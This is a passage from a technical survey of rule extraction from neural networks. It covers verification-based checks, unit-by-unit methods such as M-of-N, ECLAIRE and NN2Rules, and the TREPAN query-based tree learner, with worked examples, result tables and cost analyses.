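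The winner in 2026, α,β-CROWN, addresses the weakness of Gallant's test by bounding each unit with linear functions instead of a plain interval. In the two-unit example, it records that h1 is 1 + x2 and h2 is 1 − x2, so x2 cancels when the output adds them. Where the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. It runs these computations on graphics processors.

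Research groups and companies proposed the problems, which include these:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Time allowed per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | about 6 minutes on average |
| Image classifier (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
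| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 20 minutes on average |

The table lists the problems the tools had to attempt, whether or not they solved them, but the change in scale since 2017 is clear. Reluplex spent hours per property on the same collision-avoidance networks, and the competition now allows about two minutes.

The safeNLP queries come closest to testing a rule. A query sets an interval for each of 30 features and tests whether the network classifies every point in that box as positive. But the features are coordinates of a sentence embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a sentence, so a person can't interpret a condition on one of them. The aircraft-parts set includes a few queries that its proposers call "if-then" properties, which require the predicted lifetime to stay within a given range when the inputs stay within theirs.

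Most of the image queries cover a much smaller part of the input space than a readable rule would. They typically test whether small changes to the pixels of one photograph can change its class. For one set of image classifiers, each pixel may change by only 1/255 of its full range. Success on such a query is weak evidence that a verifier can check a rule that fixes ten pixels and leaves the other 3,000 free.

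Some of the networks are also easier to verify than an ordinary network of the same size. The safeNLP team trained its networks to be robust on the same kind of region that the queries test. Another team included networks trained with interval bounds, partly to make later verification easier. Such training fails Craven's generality criterion, so these problems may overstate how well verifiers would test rules on networks that people already use.

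### Provable reasons for one prediction

A verifier can also turn a single prediction into a rule. The procedure starts with every feature value of the input as a condition and goes through the conditions one at a time, dropping each one only if the verifier proves that the class stays the same without it. The remaining conditions are a provably sufficient reason for the prediction because they guarantee the class whatever the other features are. If the verifier answers every query, they also form a maximally general rule. This resembles Thrun's way of growing rules from examples, except that each feature is either fixed or completely free.

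The procedure needs one verification query per feature. At the competition's time limits, 30 features would take at most ten minutes, and 3,072 pixels would take up to 85 hours. If a query runs out of time, its condition must stay, and the result may be over-specific, like the rules that pass Gallant's test. Even a perfect result explains only inputs that share the feature values in its conditions.

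### Certifying one rule and describing the whole network

Faster verifiers reduce the time it takes to test a rule but not the number of rules a description needs, and either can be large while the other is small. For example, certifying a rule for the 11-of-21 unit from the previous section takes a single sum, but an exact description of the unit needs 352,716 rules.

At the other extreme, suppose the puzzle network from the NP-completeness proof outputs "true" when an assignment of 0s and 1s satisfies every clause. If the puzzle has no solution, the network always outputs "false", and one rule without conditions describes it completely. Certifying that rule means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

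A search through candidate rules also spends time on tests that fail. At one second per test, checking all five-condition rules over 100 Boolean features would take 76 years. The sets in the competition don't require such a search, since each query comes with its region already chosen.

Thrun also suggested taking candidate rules from a decision tree trained on the network's training data, and checking only those. A tree with 20 leaves then needs 20 tests. But a single counterexample is enough to fail an exact test, so even a rule that matches the network on 99% of the inputs it covers fails. Craven's TREPAN also builds a tree, but it estimates agreement with the network from membership queries and does not require proof.

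## Extracting rules unit by unit: dependence on architecture and network size

Unit-by-unit methods describe each hidden and output unit as if it were a small perceptron, which is much easier than describing a whole network at once. They then combine the descriptions.

LiMin Fu's KT, from the early 1990s, is a typical example. As Lal and Mithal describe it in *NN2Rules* (2022), KT starts at the output and searches for combinations of hidden units that switch it on or keep it off. It then does the same for the hidden units, and so on back to the inputs. Each search is exponential in the number of connections entering the unit, so Fu capped the number of conditions per rule.

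SUBSET, the version that Towell and Shavlik built for comparison with their own method, first looks for positively weighted inputs that together exceed the unit's threshold. It then looks for negatively weighted inputs that could bring the total back below the threshold. In the five-feature perceptron, this second step adds "not x5" to "x1 and x2".

Substitution then removes the hidden units from the rules, but it can increase the number of rules. If the output is on when h1 is on and h2 is off, and each of these conditions has three rules, substitution can produce nine rules, one for each pairing.

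### The M-of-N method

Towell and Shavlik designed their M-of-N method to avoid both the exponential search and the long lists of conjunctive rules. It relies on the idea that a unit often treats several inputs as interchangeable, so that only the number of true ones matters. The method has six steps:

1. Group the connections into each unit by weight. Every connection starts in its own group, and the method keeps merging the two closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
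2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop groups that have no effect. A group goes if its inputs can never decide whether the total exceeds the threshold, or if setting its contribution to zero never changes the unit's state on a training example.
4. Refit the thresholds. The first three steps change when a unit switches on, so the method freezes the weights and retrains only the biases, using a steeper transfer function that makes each unit behave more like a switch.
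5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of true inputs with the threshold.
6. Where possible, turn the weighted count into plain m-of-n tests.

In their example, a unit has seven inputs. After averaging, four have weight 1.1 and three have weight 6.1. The four weak inputs can add at most 4.4. If the threshold lies between 10.5 and 12.2, any two strong inputs exceed it, but one strong input doesn't, even with all four weak ones. The weak inputs therefore can't change the result and are dropped, which leaves the rule "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

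When two groups matter, the last step may produce several rules. Another of their examples is a unit that is on when

5.1 · (number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5 · (number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

This becomes three rules: at least 2 of {B, C, D, E}; at least 1 of {B, C, D, E} and at least 2 of {X, Y, Z}; or all of {X, Y, Z}. If simplifying a unit would take more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted version.

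Towell and Shavlik estimate that their method's running time is roughly cubic in the number of connections per unit, whereas SUBSET's is exponential. They could not give a firm bound for the retraining step, but retraining is much easier than the original training because only the biases change and usually fewer than a tenth of the connections remain.

### Tests on DNA sequences and artificial problems

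The two molecular-biology problems were to recognise promoters, which are short DNA sequences that start the expression of a gene, and splice junctions, where cells cut out superfluous DNA. The promoter data had 106 examples of 57 DNA positions each, giving 228 input units. For splice junctions, Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 examples of 60 positions. The human-written rules they built the networks from correctly classified only 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples.

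| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of SUBSET rules | 87% | 86% |
| M-of-N agreement where the network was right | 98% | 95% |
| M-of-N agreement where the network was wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Number of SUBSET rules | 322 | 364 |

These fidelity figures come from the training examples, so they don't show how well the rules match the network on new inputs. Agreement on the network's errors is also very low. The promoter problem has only two classes, so when the rules differed from the network's wrong answers, they were correct. That makes them better classifiers, but they would be of little use for finding out why the network makes mistakes.

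Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy on unseen examples in ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation. On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and from three programs that learn rules without a network, and about as accurate as the networks. On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules were no more accurate than rules from C4.5, a decision-tree program that learned directly from the data.

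For promoters, the method reduced a network of about 3,000 connections to nine rules. Five of the nine kept decimal weights, and Towell and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky". But they showed that the network had learned to ignore the part of the biologists' theory about the twist of the DNA helix.

Towell and Shavlik also tried the method on the MONKS problems, in which a program classifies 432 imaginary figures described by six features. In the second problem, a figure belongs to the class if exactly two of six conditions hold. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules with six conditions each, or one rule that combines "at least 2 of 6" with "not at least 3 of 6". They started the networks from deliberately damaged versions of the correct rule. Whenever the M-of-N method learned the concept, it extracted the correct rule. But for seven of the 15 kinds of damage, the network couldn't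 learn its training examples. An ordinary network with random starting weights learned the problem reliably from 47% of the figures, so starting from rules can also do harm.

### How the assumptions fail

Both KT and the M-of-N method treat every hidden unit as either on or off. This can produce a wrong rule, as it does for the two-unit ReLU network of the previous section. Its hidden units are h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5, which happens exactly when x1 is true. If we treat each unit as either 0 or 1, the sum exceeds 1.5 only when both are on. Unit h1 is on if x1 or x2 is true, and h2 is on if x1 is true and x2 is false. Substitution gives "if x1 and not x2, then true", which is wrong when both features are true. On that input h2 is off, but h1 has an activation of 2, which exceeds the threshold on its own.

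Logistic units can take any value between 0 and 1. Craven notes that trained hidden units often take intermediate values, and that the assumption that activations are near 0 or 1 is often poor even for output units. With several classes, the decision procedure usually picks the most active output unit, whether or not it is close to 1.

The M-of-N method also needs weights that fall into groups. Suppose a unit has inputs A, B, C and D with weights 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a threshold of 4.5. The weights are too far apart to merge, so the weighted rule only restates the original unit. Forcing them into one group with an average weight of 2.5 gives the rule "at least 2 of {A, B, C, D}", which is wrong when only A and B are true, or only A and C. Networks built from rules start with grouped weights, which tend to stay grouped during training, but ordinary networks start without these groups.

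One remedy is to change how the network is trained. In 1993, Craven and Shavlik extended the M-of-N method to ordinary networks by adding a term to the training objective that draws weights into clusters (soft weight-sharing). By Craven's account, Blasig's method pushes every weight towards −6, 0 or 6 and every bias towards an odd multiple of 3. A unit with three weights of 6 and a bias of −9 then translates directly into the rule "at least 2 of 3". Setiono and Liu repeatedly pruned connections, replaced each hidden unit's activations with a few discrete values, and retrained the network to compensate.

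Craven objects that a network trained in a special way may learn something different from an ordinary one. If the ordinary network predicts best on a problem, rules from the special one don't explain the ordinary network. These methods also can't help someone who has a trained network and can't retrain it.

KT and the M-of-N method are also restricted to Boolean inputs, so a real-valued feature such as blood pressure first has to be divided into ranges. The extracted rules can then have boundaries only where these ranges begin and end, even if the original network was more precise.

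A rule about a hidden unit is understandable only if the unit represents a recognizable concept. Towell and Shavlik could keep names such as "minus35", which refers to a region of the promoter, because they had built a hidden unit for each concept in the biologists' rules and assumed that training would not change its meaning much. When an ordinary network spreads a concept over many units, the rules for any one unit describe only an unnamed part of that concept.

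### More units, more rules

Because the description has a part for every unit, it grows with the network even if the function stays the same. For example, a network might have 21 hidden units that all copy x1, and an output unit that is on when at least 11 of them are on. The single rule "if x1, then true" describes this network, but an exact description of the output unit takes 352,716 conjunctive rules, as it did for the 11-of-21 unit discussed earlier. Substituting x1 for the hidden units reduces each of these rules to "if x1, then true", but only after the search has listed them all.

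If the output rule is written as an m-of-n test, there are only 22 rules before substitution, one per unit, but doubling the hidden layer still nearly doubles that number. Hidden units in real networks are also rarely exact copies of each other. If one responds to "x1 and not x7" and another to "x1 or x9", the substituted rules no longer simplify to a single rule, even if the differences cancel out in the network's output.

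### Chaining decision trees through a deep network

Later methods replaced the search through weights with decision trees learned from activations. CRED did this in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer, and DeepRED extended it to deep networks in 2016. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes how DeepRED and REM-D, a faster related method, work.

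One unit-by-unit method runs the training inputs through the network and records every activation. A decision tree then learns to predict the class from the last hidden layer, which gives rules with conditions such as "unit 5 is above 0.3". For each condition, another tree learns to predict whether it holds, using the previous layer's activations. That tree's rules replace the condition, and the process repeats until the rules refer only to input features.

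This removes several of the earlier restrictions. A tree can split an activation at any value and can use the same unit at several thresholds, so units need not behave like on/off switches. Lal and Mithal write that DeepRED assumes they do, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran a version of it on a ReLU network. Inputs can also be real-valued.

But the number of rules can now grow exponentially during substitution. If a rule has two conditions and the trees supply N1 rules for one and N2 for the other, substitution produces N1 · N2 combined rules. Suppose that a rule has three conditions, and that the trees supply five rules for each, with three conditions per rule. The first substitution gives 5³ = 125 rules with nine conditions each. If the same holds for those conditions, the second substitution gives 5⁹ rules for each of the 125, or about 244 million in total. Some will be duplicates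 or contradictions, but the method has to find and remove them.

REM-D reduces memory use by substituting rules as soon as it extracts them, and it uses C5.0, a more efficient successor to DeepRED's C4.5. REM-D's running time is still exponential in the worst case. The trees are also approximations that build on one another, so their errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

### ECLAIRE: explaining each rule as a whole

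Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid this multiplication in their own method, ECLAIRE. It works as follows:

1. Label every training input with the class the network gives it.
2. For each hidden layer separately, use C5.0 to learn rules that predict this class from the layer's activations.
3. Take each of these rules and mark which training inputs satisfy its whole condition. Use C5.0 again to learn rules that predict this directly from the input features.
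4. Give the new rules the class of the rule they replace, and put the rules from all layers into one set. For a new input, the rules that apply vote on the class.

A rule with three conditions now needs one tree instead of three. If each tree gives five rules, the result is five rules instead of the 125 combinations from three trees. Rules also don't have to be chained from layer to layer, because every layer connects directly to the inputs.

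The running time is polynomial. A tree learned from N examples has at most N leaves, so each layer gives at most N rules, and ECLAIRE learns one more tree for each. With C5.0, the time grows as

d · N³ · m

where d is the number of hidden layers and m is the number of units in the widest layer, counting the inputs. The growth is linear in both the depth of the network and the number of inputs. By the same reasoning, the rule set can have on the order of d · N² rules, so a polynomial running time doesn't guarantee that anyone can read the result.

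They tested ECLAIRE on six tasks with fivefold cross-validation, on a 2016 laptop with a limit of six hours per run. The networks had two to five hidden layers of 8 to 128 units. One baseline was a black-box method that used C5.0 to learn rules from the training inputs and the network's outputs, without using any hidden layer. Each cell in the table below gives the fidelity, the number of rules and the running time.

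| Task | Examples, features | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Black-box C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1,000, 10 | 88.2%, 3,337, 116 s | 91.4%, 87, 4 s | 53%, 1, 0.2 s |
| Breast cancer, receptor status | 1,980, 1,000 | 92.3%, 1,573, 155 s | 94.7%, 48, 61 s | 93%, 22, 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 1,695, 1,004 | 89.4%, 71, 129 s | 89.4%, 30, 54 s | 89.3%, 13, 17 s |
| Gamma rays (MAGIC) | 19,020, 10 | 81.1%, 3,617, 356 s | 87.4%, 396, 58 s | 85.4%, 58, 3 s |
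| Neutrinos (MiniBooNE) | 130,065, 50 | 87.3%, 1,183, 2,981 s | 94.6%, 1,485, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151, 87 s |
| Letters, 26 classes | 20,000, 16 | 4%, 13,144, 1,577 s | 55.7%, 1,219, 473 s | 60.3%, 468, 5 s |

ECLAIRE matches or exceeds REM-D's fidelity on every task and produces fewer rules on all but one. The exception is MiniBooNE, where REM-D needed such heavy pruning to finish within six hours that its rules fitted the network poorly. REM-D's results also varied widely across data splits. On XOR, the standard deviation of its rule count was almost twice the mean.

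The comparison with the black-box baseline is much closer. XOR is the only task where using the network's hidden layers made a large difference. In XOR, the class depends on whether exactly one of the first two features is above one half, and the other eight features are irrelevant. Neither relevant feature predicts the class on its own, so a tree learner that picks one feature at a time finds no useful first split and stops. The network's hidden layers have already combined the two features, and ECLAIRE can use the result.

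On the other five tasks, ECLAIRE's fidelity ranged from 4.6 points below the baseline's to 2 points above it. ECLAIRE produced two to ten times as many rules and took three to a hundred times as long. The tumour-type task does little to distinguish the methods, because 91.3% of the patients have the same type. Always predicting that type would be more accurate than using ECLAIRE's rules, which were right for 88.9% of patients. However, ECLAIRE's rules were better than the baseline's at ranking patients by likely type.

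On the letters task, the choice of tree learner mattered more than access to the hidden layers. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues replaced C5.0 with CART, another tree learner, the black-box baseline's fidelity rose from 60.3% to 85.2%, and it produced 1,094 rules in under 2 seconds. ECLAIRE reached 85.3% with 3,706 rules in 100 seconds. A version of ECLAIRE that also learned rules directly from the inputs reached 88.8% but needed about 4,800 rules.

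The pruning setting for each method was chosen for its results on the test data, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic. The baseline is also a weak form of black-box extraction because it labels only the existing training inputs, whereas a method such as TREPAN can also create new inputs and have the network label them.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that ECLAIRE's rule sets grow with the amount of data and the size of the model. Using half the training data on MiniBooNE halved the running time and the number of rules, and lowered fidelity by less than half a percentage point. Using only every third hidden layer also halved both, with little loss of fidelity. Much of the rule set therefore seems redundant.

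ECLAIRE is classified as decompositional, but it uses each hidden layer's activations as another set of features for a tree learner, without examining weights or describing individual units. It therefore avoids many of the older criticisms of decompositional methods, and its rules carry no guarantee for inputs outside the training data.

### NN2Rules: exact rules for ReLU networks

Lal and Mithal's NN2Rules takes the opposite approach and keeps the description exact. For each ReLU unit, it records a linear function and the condition under which that function applies. In the two-unit network above, h1 is always x1 + x2, while h2 is 1 − x2 if x1 is true and 0 otherwise. Adding these functions gives the correct rule, "if x1, then true", which the on/off rules missed.

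For a unit in a later layer, the method has to combine the rules of all the units that feed into it. If p units have n rules each, there are n^p combinations, or 10^12 for six units with 100 rules each. Lal and Mithal avoid checking them all by listing the features in the same fixed order in every rule. Two rules are then compatible only if one is the beginning of the other, and a single pass through two sorted lists finds all the compatible pairs. Two lists of n rules combine into at most 2n, so the six units give at most 600.

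Because the order of the features is fixed, a rule about the third feature must also mention the first two, even if they don't matter, so one general rule may split into many narrow ones.

They tested the method on four datasets with six to nine categorical features, after dividing numerical features into three ranges. All the networks had just six units in the first hidden layer and three in the second.

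| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules for the positive class | Rules that cover a training example | Fidelity of those rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The full rule lists have 100% fidelity by construction, but a network with nine hidden units needed 12,802 rules for the income data. Even if the network classified every possible input as positive, each rule would cover only 8.5 inputs on average.

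Keeping only the rules that cover a training example makes the list much shorter, but the list is no longer guaranteed to match the network. Lal and Mithal argue that exact rules are especially useful for studying a network's mistakes, because trees fitted to its outputs often fail to reproduce them. The full lists have this advantage, but the shortened ones don't always. On the nursery data, the shortened list matched the network on 53% of its test errors, while a tree trained on the network's outputs matched it on 87.5%.

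### Convolutional networks, one layer at a time

Image classifiers usually contain convolutional layers, in which each unit depends on a small patch of the image and many units share the same weights. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) tests how well m-of-n rules can describe the units in each layer of such a network.

For each unit, one extraction method picks the activation threshold that gives the most information about the network's final answer, then picks thresholds for the unit's inputs in a similar way. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every m-of-n rule over the first input, the first two, and so on. This gives on the order of n² rules for a unit with n inputs, instead of an exponential number. The search scores each rule by its error plus a penalty for complexity. Varying the penalty shows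 how much accuracy is lost by using a simpler rule.

In a network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 128 units, trained to read handwritten digits, only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. The 128-unit layer was the hardest to describe. Odense and d'Avila Garcez think this is because its units have many inputs that are too weak individually to include in a rule but make a difference together. The M-of-N method, by contrast, drops groups of weak inputs on the assumption that they make no difference even together.

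For the output layer, rules matched the network 98.7% of the time at a small fraction of the maximum complexity, and results were similar for networks trained on faces and on pictures of clothing. Some rules mentioned only 3 of the 128 units. These rules show which hidden units the network uses for a digit, but not what the units detect in the image.

The result also depended on how the network was built and trained. Units with the tanh transfer function, which levels off at both ends and so behaves more like a switch, had simpler rules than ReLUs. When the earlier layers were trained to reconstruct images instead of recognising digits, no rules of any complexity were accurate, even for the output layer.

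If anything, these tests make unit-by-unit extraction look better than it is, because Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each layer's rules the network's true activations as inputs. In a complete chain, errors would build up from one layer to the next. However, their search didn't cover all possible rules, and they accept that a more thorough one might find better rules for the hidden layers.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

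*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) drops layer-by-layer substitution. It picks one layer and finds the units most active for each class. It turns each unit into a yes-or-no condition, whether the unit is above its threshold, and learns a small set of rules over these conditions. A separate step then explains each condition in terms of the inputs, for example with a decision tree.

On the gamma-ray task, NeuroLogic reached 90.8% fidelity with 6 rules in 17 seconds. In the same tests, ECLAIRE reached 87.4% with 392 rules in 240 seconds, and CGXplain, a 2023 method, reached 91.5% with 7 rules in 45 seconds. On the receptor-status task, NeuroLogic was the least faithful of the three, at 92.7% compared with 94.7% for both of the others.

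Their claim about shorter rules needs more caution. Their table lists an average length of 263 conditions for ECLAIRE's rules on XOR, but ECLAIRE's own paper reports 87 rules with about 3 conditions each. The 263 appears to be the total for the whole set, while NeuroLogic's figure is an average per rule.

Two papers from 2026 show that the older designs are still in use. *xDNN(ASP)* uses C5.0 to learn rules between each layer and the next, and writes them as a logic program. *Bern2Edge* derives rules from the shape of a network's learned transfer functions, which must be based on Bernstein polynomials, so it can't extract rules from a network already trained with ordinary units.

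### Which criticisms still apply

Several of the standard criticisms are true of the early methods but not of the whole approach:

| | KT | M-of-N | DeepRED and REM-D | ECLAIRE | NN2Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treats hidden units as switches | yes | yes | no | no | not for ReLUs |
| Needs special units, training or starting weights | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Needs discrete inputs | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
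| Can take exponential time | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Rules may disagree with the network | yes | yes | yes | yes | not for ReLUs |

NN2Rules can take exponential time because an exact list of conjunctive rules can itself be exponentially long, as it is for the 11-of-21 unit. ECLAIRE is fast because its rules can be approximate. None of these methods guarantees a description that is both exact and short.

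Methods that extract rules unit by unit all need access to the network's weights or activations, so they can't be used by someone who can only send inputs to a model and receive answers, as with many commercial systems. Craven adds that other classifiers, such as those that compare a new case with stored examples, are just as hard to understand. These have no hidden units to describe, but they can still answer membership queries.

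## Learning a tree from queries: the TREPAN algorithm and its cost

TREPAN uses a classifier only to answer membership queries. It developed from an earlier algorithm that relied on subset queries, which are much harder to answer.

### Extraction as a learning problem

In 1994, Craven and Shavlik recast rule extraction as a learning problem instead of a search. Their algorithm used training examples and subset queries to learn conjunctive and m-of-n rules. It could query the network for more evidence, whereas most learning programs have only a fixed set of examples.

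A learner can turn one example into a rule with one subset query per feature, dropping conditions one at a time as in the procedure for finding a provable reason for one prediction. Take an input to the five-feature perceptron in which x1, x2 and x4 are true and x3 and x5 are false, so the answer is "true". The learner starts with all five values as conditions and, after five subset queries, has dropped x4 and "not x3". This leaves the maximally general rule "x1 and x2 and not x5". With 100 Boolean features, the learner needs 100 subset queries per rule, whereas a search would have to consider 2.4 billion candidates with exactly five conditions.

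Craven and Shavlik report that their algorithm was more efficient than conventional search in their experiments. But finding each rule faster does not shorten the rule set, and by 1996 they cited this work as part of their evidence that purely conjunctive rule sets are typically too complex to understand.

### Cheaper queries and a different kind of description

TREPAN changed both the queries and the output. Craven gives three reasons for switching to membership queries. Each query takes only one pass through the network, and almost any classifier can answer it. The third reason is that the available methods for answering subset queries for networks with hidden units, such as Thrun's validity interval analysis, may confirm only rules that are narrower than necessary. The disadvantage is that a membership query gives the class of only one input, so TREPAN can only estimate how the network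 behaves across a region.

TREPAN outputs a decision tree because a tree assigns a class to every input from the start, even when it has only one leaf. A rule set grown from examples, like Thrun's for the robot arm, leaves some inputs uncovered, and these become harder to find as the rules accumulate. With a tree, the algorithm instead looks for the leaves that disagree most with the network, which is much easier.

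TREPAN has to choose which inputs to query because most problems have far too many possible inputs for the simpler plan of labeling them all and giving the results to an ordinary tree learner.

(A trepan is a surgical saw for opening the skull. Craven chose the name mainly for that image, but it also stands for "Trees parroting networks".)

### Enough examples at every node

TREPAN first runs the training examples through the network and replaces their true classes with the network's predictions, so the tree also learns the network's mistakes.

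An ordinary tree learner runs short of data as the tree gets deeper, because each test divides the examples among its branches. One of Craven and Shavlik's experiments used about 421 DNA sequences to train a promoter classifier. Four levels of tests that split them evenly would leave about 26 at each of 16 nodes, which is very little evidence for choosing another test. TREPAN brings every node up to a minimum sample size by generating new inputs and having the network label them. Craven and Shavlik set the minimum at 1,000, so a node with 26 training examples would get 974 queries.

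To reach the node, each new input must give the right outcome on every test along the path from the root. Single-feature tests restrict the values that a feature may take. TREPAN draws the values from an instance model, which estimates from the training data how often each value of each feature occurs.

An m-of-n test takes more work because an input can pass it in many ways. TREPAN picks one of the n conditions at random, favouring those the instance model makes more likely, and forces it to hold. It repeats this until m conditions hold, then draws the remaining values freely. To generate an input that fails the test, it forces n − m + 1 conditions to be false.

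Craven writes that this procedure follows the instance model's distribution for inputs that satisfy the constraints, but his own example shows a bias. In it, an input passes the test if x1 is below 0.6 or x2 is true. Given the test higher in the tree, these conditions have probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2. The instance model treats them as independent, so a quarter of the inputs that pass should meet both. TREPAN forces one condition and leaves the other to chance, so 40% of its queries meet both. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that fail would remove the bias but could take a long time if few inputs pass.

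TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, satisfying one test could violate another, and finding an input that satisfies them all would be NP-hard in general. Craven adds that the restriction makes trees easier to read.

### Building an m-of-n test

To choose a test for a node, TREPAN first scores every test on a single feature. A feature with several values gives one candidate per value, such as "colour is red". For a real-valued feature, the candidate thresholds are the midpoints between neighbouring values in the training examples where the class changes. Fayyad and Irani proved in 1992 that the best threshold always lies between examples of different classes.

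The score is the information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the class. If a share p of the instances at a node belongs to one of two classes, the uncertainty in bits is

−p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty at a node is 1 when the classes are equally common and 0 when only one is present. The gain is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty of the node's branches, weighted by how many instances go down each.

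The search for an m-of-n test starts from the best single-feature test. At each step, it adds a condition and either leaves m unchanged or raises it by one. Suppose a tree for the five-feature perceptron already tests x1 at the root. The network outputs "true" for half of the 16 inputs where x1 is true.

| Test | "True" among inputs that pass | "True" among inputs that fail | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
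| x2 | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.19 |
| at least 2 of {x2, x3} | 4 of 4 | 4 of 12 | 0.31 |
| at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5} | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1.00 |

Two steps turn x2 into a test that separates the classes completely. The finished tree has two tests and matches the network's output on every input.

Trying every m-of-n test is feasible only for a few features. Alexander and Mozer count 393,660 possible tests over ten inputs and more than 46 billion over twenty. The step-by-step search scores at most about 800 tests per step for 100 Boolean features, but it can miss the best test.

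Craven and Shavlik's first published version of TREPAN uses hill climbing, which keeps only the best test found so far, and scores tests by gain ratio, a variant of information gain. Craven's later version uses plain information gain and a beam search that keeps the best two tests. He justifies the beam with the target "at least 2 of {not x1, not x2, not x3}", which he says hill climbing would miss if it started from x1 instead of "not x1". But an input fails this test exactly when it passes "at least 2 of {x1, x2, x3}", so starting from x1 leads to the same split with the two branches swapped.

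A better argument for the beam is that a search may have to pass through a slightly worse test to reach a good one. At the root of the perceptron's tree, x1 has a gain of 0.31, and every one-step change to it lowers the gain. But "at least 3 of {x1, x2, x3, not x5}" has a gain of 0.59, and a search can reach it by also keeping "x1 and x2", whose gain is 0.30. In this case, stopping at x1 does hill climbing no harm, because the test in the table then completes the tree.

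With many candidate conditions, a search can always find one that raises the gain a little by chance. TREPAN therefore accepts a change only if a chi-squared test shows that the new test divides the instances significantly differently from the old one. When the search ends, TREPAN drops any conditions it can without lowering the gain.

### Expanding the leaf with the most disagreement

Most tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. The order makes little difference to them because they decide whether to stop at each node separately. TREPAN has a limit on the size of the whole tree, so it matters which leaves it expands first. It picks the leaf N with the highest value of

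reach(N) · (1 − fidelity(N))

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that reach the leaf, and fidelity(N) is the share of those inputs on which the leaf's class matches the network's. If 40% of inputs reach a leaf and its class matches the network's on 95% of them, its score is 0.02. A leaf that only 10% of inputs reach, with a fidelity of 70%, scores 0.03, so TREPAN expands it first.

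A leaf's score is the fraction of all inputs that reach the leaf and on which the tree disagrees with the network. The scores of all leaves sum to the tree's total disagreement. A leaf's score is the most that splitting it could reduce this disagreement, but even the best available test may reduce it very little.

### When TREPAN stops

TREPAN stops expanding a node if the inputs that reach it almost certainly belong to one class. If all the answers so far agree, it calculates how many unanimous answers it needs before it can conclude that at most a share e of the node's inputs belong to other classes. The number is

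z² · (1 − e) / e

where z depends on the accepted risk of error. Craven and Shavlik set both the tolerance e and this risk to 0.05. For a risk of 0.05, z is 1.645, so the formula gives 2.706 · 0.95 / 0.05 = 51.4, or 52 answers. A single dissenting answer means that the node is not pure.

The formula is an approximation that slightly underestimates the number of answers needed. If exactly 95% of a node's inputs belong to the class, 52 random answers all agree 6.9% of the time. It takes 59 answers to bring this below 5%. The difference hardly matters in Craven's later version, where each node receives its minimum sample before the purity test. With a minimum of 1,000, a node passes only if all 1,000 answers agree, which at the same 5% risk limits exceptions to about 0.3% of the node's inputs.

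The number of answers needed does not depend on the number of features. A rule with three conditions over 100 Boolean features covers about 1.6 × 10^29 inputs, and 59 answers are still enough. But they prove much less than a subset query would, because they support only the claim that at least 95% of the inputs TREPAN would generate at this node belong to the class. If the network classifies just one of the covered inputs differently, TREPAN will almost certainly miss it.

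The user can also limit the number of tests (internal nodes) in the tree. Craven and Shavlik allowed 15, as many as in a complete binary tree with four levels of tests. TREPAN adds one test at a time, so it produces a sequence of larger and larger trees, and it can return the one with the highest fidelity on a separate validation set. Finally, it replaces any subtree whose leaves all have the same class with a single leaf, which makes the tree smaller without changing its predictions.

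CART and C4.5 instead grow an oversized tree and then prune it, because a test that seems useless on its own may make the next one useful. In the XOR task from the previous section, neither relevant feature has any gain alone. Craven found no sign of this problem in TREPAN's results and suggests that m-of-n tests are less prone to it. For XOR, the test "at least 1 of 2" has a gain of 0.31. But the search must start from a single feature, and when eight irrelevant features score as well as the two relevant ones, it may start from an irrelevant one and never find this test.

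### The cost of expanding one node

Craven worked out how the time to expand a node grows with the size of the problem. His formula uses four quantities:

- m is the number of instances at the node, counting both training examples and queries.
- n is the number of features.
- v is the largest number of values that any discrete feature can take, or 2 if all features are real-valued.
- d is the node's depth in the tree.

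(Here m and n are unrelated to the m and n in "m-of-n".)

Building the test takes the most time. A test can contain up to n·v conditions, so applying it to m instances takes on the order of m·n·v operations. Each step of the search considers on the order of m·n changes, because each of the n features may have up to m thresholds. The search adds one condition per step and can continue for up to n·v steps. Multiplying the three gives

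O(m² · n³ · v²)

where O means that the time grows no faster than this, apart from a constant factor. Generating the instances takes O(d·m²·n·v + d·m·n²·v²), which is no larger as long as the depth does not exceed the number of features. If TREPAN uses only single-feature tests, the cost of expanding a node falls to O(d·m²·n), and generating the instances becomes the most expensive part.

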